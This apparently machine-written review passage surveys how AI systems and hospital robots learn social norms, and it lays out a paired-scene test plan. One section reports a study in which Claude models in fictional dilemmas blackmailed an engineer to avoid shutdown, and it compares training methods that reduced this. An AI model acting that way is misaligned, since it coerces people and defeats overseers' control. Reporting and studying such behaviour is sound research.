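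In their July 2026 study, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues compared imitation with explicit principles. Ninety-six people played 3,456 short two-player games in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car approaching the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained 50 points. If they crashed, both scores were wiped out, and the driver lost a further 100 points and the pedestrian 150.

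By comparing good games with bad ones, the researchers identified three principles, each with its own measure.

- The outcome should become predictable early. They measured this by entropy, −Σp log₂ p, where the probabilities are for the car going first, the pedestrian going first, and a crash. Three equally likely outcomes give 1.58 bits, while probabilities of .9, .05 and .05 give 0.57.
- The players' priorities should fit together. An angle of 0° means that a player favours only their own progress, and 90° only the other's. In good games the two angles quickly add up to about 90°, because one player goes and the other yields.
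- The player with the advantage, from position, speed or being in the car, should usually go first.

The researchers put these principles into the instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and trained a small, fast program to copy its decisions. In live games, a person and this program together scored nearly four times as much as a person and a program made from the plain instructions, and 43% more than two people. But the three principles raised the score only 12% above what instructions that put avoiding crashes first achieved.

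Yang and colleagues also trained four programs to imitate the human players. When the programs played each other, none of the four matched the program with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training games didn't show players recovering from a bad start. DAgger addresses the same weakness by labelling the learner's own mistakes. A ward team should label its awkward encounters and keep them in the training data, rather than use only flawless ones.

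Their conclusion that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination goes further than their evidence. The imitators learned only from the recorded games, while the program with the principles had copied a large language model that already contained a great deal of knowledge about traffic and people. A larger imitator, or one trained on far more games, might have performed as well. The principles also came from the recordings, so the study supports analysing demonstrations as well as copying them.

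### Learning from labelled video

RobotEQ-Video extends the RobotEQ labels from still images to video. Each clip comes with several possible robot actions, which people have marked "Should" or "Should Not". Che, Fang and Lian used 2,146 of these clips, with 17,544 possible actions, to improve models' judgement of when to help (*How to Learn from Videos through Recursive Self-Improvement for Socially Proactive Intelligence?*, November 2026).

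Their method revises the model's instructions for giving advice and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model first writes short advice about a clip, such as offering to help two people with a basket if they struggle, and then judges the actions. To score the advice, the developers compare the model's judgements with and without it, counting the mistakes it corrected and subtracting the right answers it spoiled. The model then rewrites the instructions, in at most 100 words, and the developers keep a new version only if it scores better, including on clips set aside for checking.

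The method improved all eight small open models in the study. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 213 test clips are typical. Macro-F1 is an F1 score that weights "Should" and "Should Not" equally.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The clip alone | 70.3% | 69.3 |
| Advice from a fixed bank of rules drawn from the training clips | 72.1% | 67.4 |
| Its own advice, with the first instructions | 71.3% | 70.0 |
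| Its own advice, with the improved instructions | 76.2% | 73.5 |

The rule bank raised accuracy but made the model's performance less balanced across the two labels, so looking up a stored case was little better than having no help. In one example, the improved instructions stressed checking what a person wants before helping and doing no more than necessary. Instructions developed with one model also helped three others, so labelled video can evidently yield lessons general enough to write down in a paragraph.

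It is less certain how much this would help a robot. The models saw only eight frames per clip, too few to judge a pause, and no robot carried out the actions. Che and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked the best test results afterwards, which may exaggerate the gains. The models were also small, so a team using a leading model should first check whether it already gives the right answers.

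### Whether examples teach a norm or only the cases

Developers of language models have met the same problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

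When the examples also explained why the AI was behaving well, the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell to about 3%. But the training cases closely resembled the test, and the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. The researchers regard such training as risky because it lowers the score they would use to detect a problem without doing much to fix it.

Training generalised better with a set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice but never had to act itself. These conversations improved the test score as much as the scenarios with reasons did, using about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of scenarios, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the final step, in which Claude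 rewrote each answer to fit its written principles.

This is a strong argument for recording reasons in a norm dataset. If an annotator has written "He'd only just got to sleep", the developer can train the system to give that reason along with the label. The system may then also keep quiet near a patient with a migraine, even though no clip showed one. Wu and colleagues' results on Mandarin conversations support the same conclusion.

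But these experiments used text, and only part of what they taught would apply to a robot in a room. Reasons can help a robot decide whether to enter, whom to tell about a visitor's question, or which of two requests comes first. Current models already handle many such choices once somebody states the rule. The team still has to record distances, pauses and movements, because reasons can't supply them. HABIT's early operators were already trying to give way to their partners, but the robot kept hitting people until the operators demonstrated a better movement. The robot also has to notice that the patient is asleep, and ethical advice won't help if it mistakes closed eyes for open ones.

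### A test plan

Suppose the Porto team has made recordings on ten wards and wants to know whether its meal robot has learned manners or only the habits of those wards.

1. Before training, set aside two whole wards and everyone who works on them, along with one group that appears nowhere in the training data, such as night staff. Splitting the clips at random would put the same nurses in the training and test sets.
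2. Stage 50 pairs of scenes that differ in one social detail. The patient is asleep in one and awake in the other, or the voice by the bed comes from a doctor in one and a television in the other. Count a pair as correct only if the robot acts well in both scenes.
3. Add 20 pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a blanket, where the robot should do the same thing both times.
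4. Build four versions of the robot from the same model and controls. One has no new data, one has the norms written into its instructions, one has the recordings, and one has both the written norms and the recordings.
5. Choose the settings using the eight training wards, then run the tests on the two other wards once.
6. Let the versions deliver meals to people who have agreed to take part and do not know which version they have. Keep a supervisor within reach of the stop button. Count completed deliveries, collisions and corrections, and ask people afterwards what they let pass.
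7. Report every score separately for patients, visitors and staff, and for each ward.

Testing on paired scenes is the easiest way to guard against a misleading score. If the right action is to wait in one scene of each pair and to enter in the other, a robot that always waits gets half the scenes right but never both scenes in a pair. A robot that chooses at random gets both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

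The live trials need more visits than most robot studies have. With 20 trials per version, two success rates have to differ by about 30 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, the team needs about 290 visits per version, or 1,160 for all four. At 60 visits a day, that takes about 20 days. Visits to the same patients resemble each other, so the number needed is actually higher. Success rates for small groups of visits are also imprecise. For example, a rate of 80% from 30 night visits has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

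Some patterns should worry the team even if the average looks good. If the robot does well on the training wards but fails the pairs on the new ones, it has probably memorised places. If complaints and deliveries fall together, it is avoiding people. If the version with only the written norms does as well as the version that also has the recordings, the recordings have added nothing the test can detect, and the team should stop paying for more filming.

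### Norms that change after release

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, rejects the idea of collecting norms and storing them in a machine. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that norms are the changing result of people judging each other's behaviour, arguing about it and settling disputes, rather than objects a developer can extract. Someone new to a community can work out what is acceptable there, mostly by watching. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence and wants AI systems to have it instead of a list of norms.

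At the talk, a listener asked whether developers could extract a person's mental model of these norms by training on that person's ratings. Hadfield agreed that people have such a model but replied that it goes out of date, so a machine must keep observing after its training ends. The example was mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot trained on hospital footage from 2019 would have learned that it was normal for visitors not to wear masks, and a few months later it would have been badly wrong.

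The objection is weaker for ordinary manners, since the Global Study found little overall change in them over two decades. It is much stronger for emergencies, for new technology, and for a robot that moves to another ward, where the norms may differ as soon as it arrives. HABIT and RobotEQ do not test whether a machine could notice such a difference unaided. Hadfield's group is testing whether AI agents do this better when they pay particular attention to what others punish, but Hadfield reported no results in the talk.

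Collection can continue after release, which answers part of the objection. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue program that revises its permissions whenever a person states a new one. In the paper's example, Karli forbids it to share her medical records, but after her wedding she lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions. The narrower permission makes an exception to the ban. If she later repeats the ban, it cancels the exception. The program treats sensitive acts as forbidden unless she has permitted them, and it checks her current wishes before carrying out a plan.

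If the hospital introduces masks on a Monday, stating the new norm in a sentence can change what the robot does that morning, whereas a penalty model needs many corrections. Recordings and corrections can follow for the details, such as how people signal that they haven't heard through a mask. The team should store the date of each one, because otherwise 500 old clips of bare faces will outweigh 20 new corrections and the robot will keep treating the old norm as current.

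Olson and colleagues handle one person's explicit statements, but a ward has dozens of people who may not mean what they say. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024) gives the example of a barista who has just been scolded by the boss and shouts at a customer to put on shoes. It suggests that a learner estimate how often it would express its true view in the speaker's position, and trust the speaker to that degree. The robot might similarly give less weight to a correction that a nurse makes in front of a senior doctor.

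A robot that keeps learning can also learn from people who want to mislead it. Olson and Forbus, in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, address this with a few moral rules that no teaching can override, while leaving conventions open to change. On the ward, visitors could then teach the robot where to leave the tray, but nobody could teach it to ignore a patient calling for help. The team should also rerun its paired scenes after every update, because a correction that improves the robot's behavior on one ward can make it worse on another.
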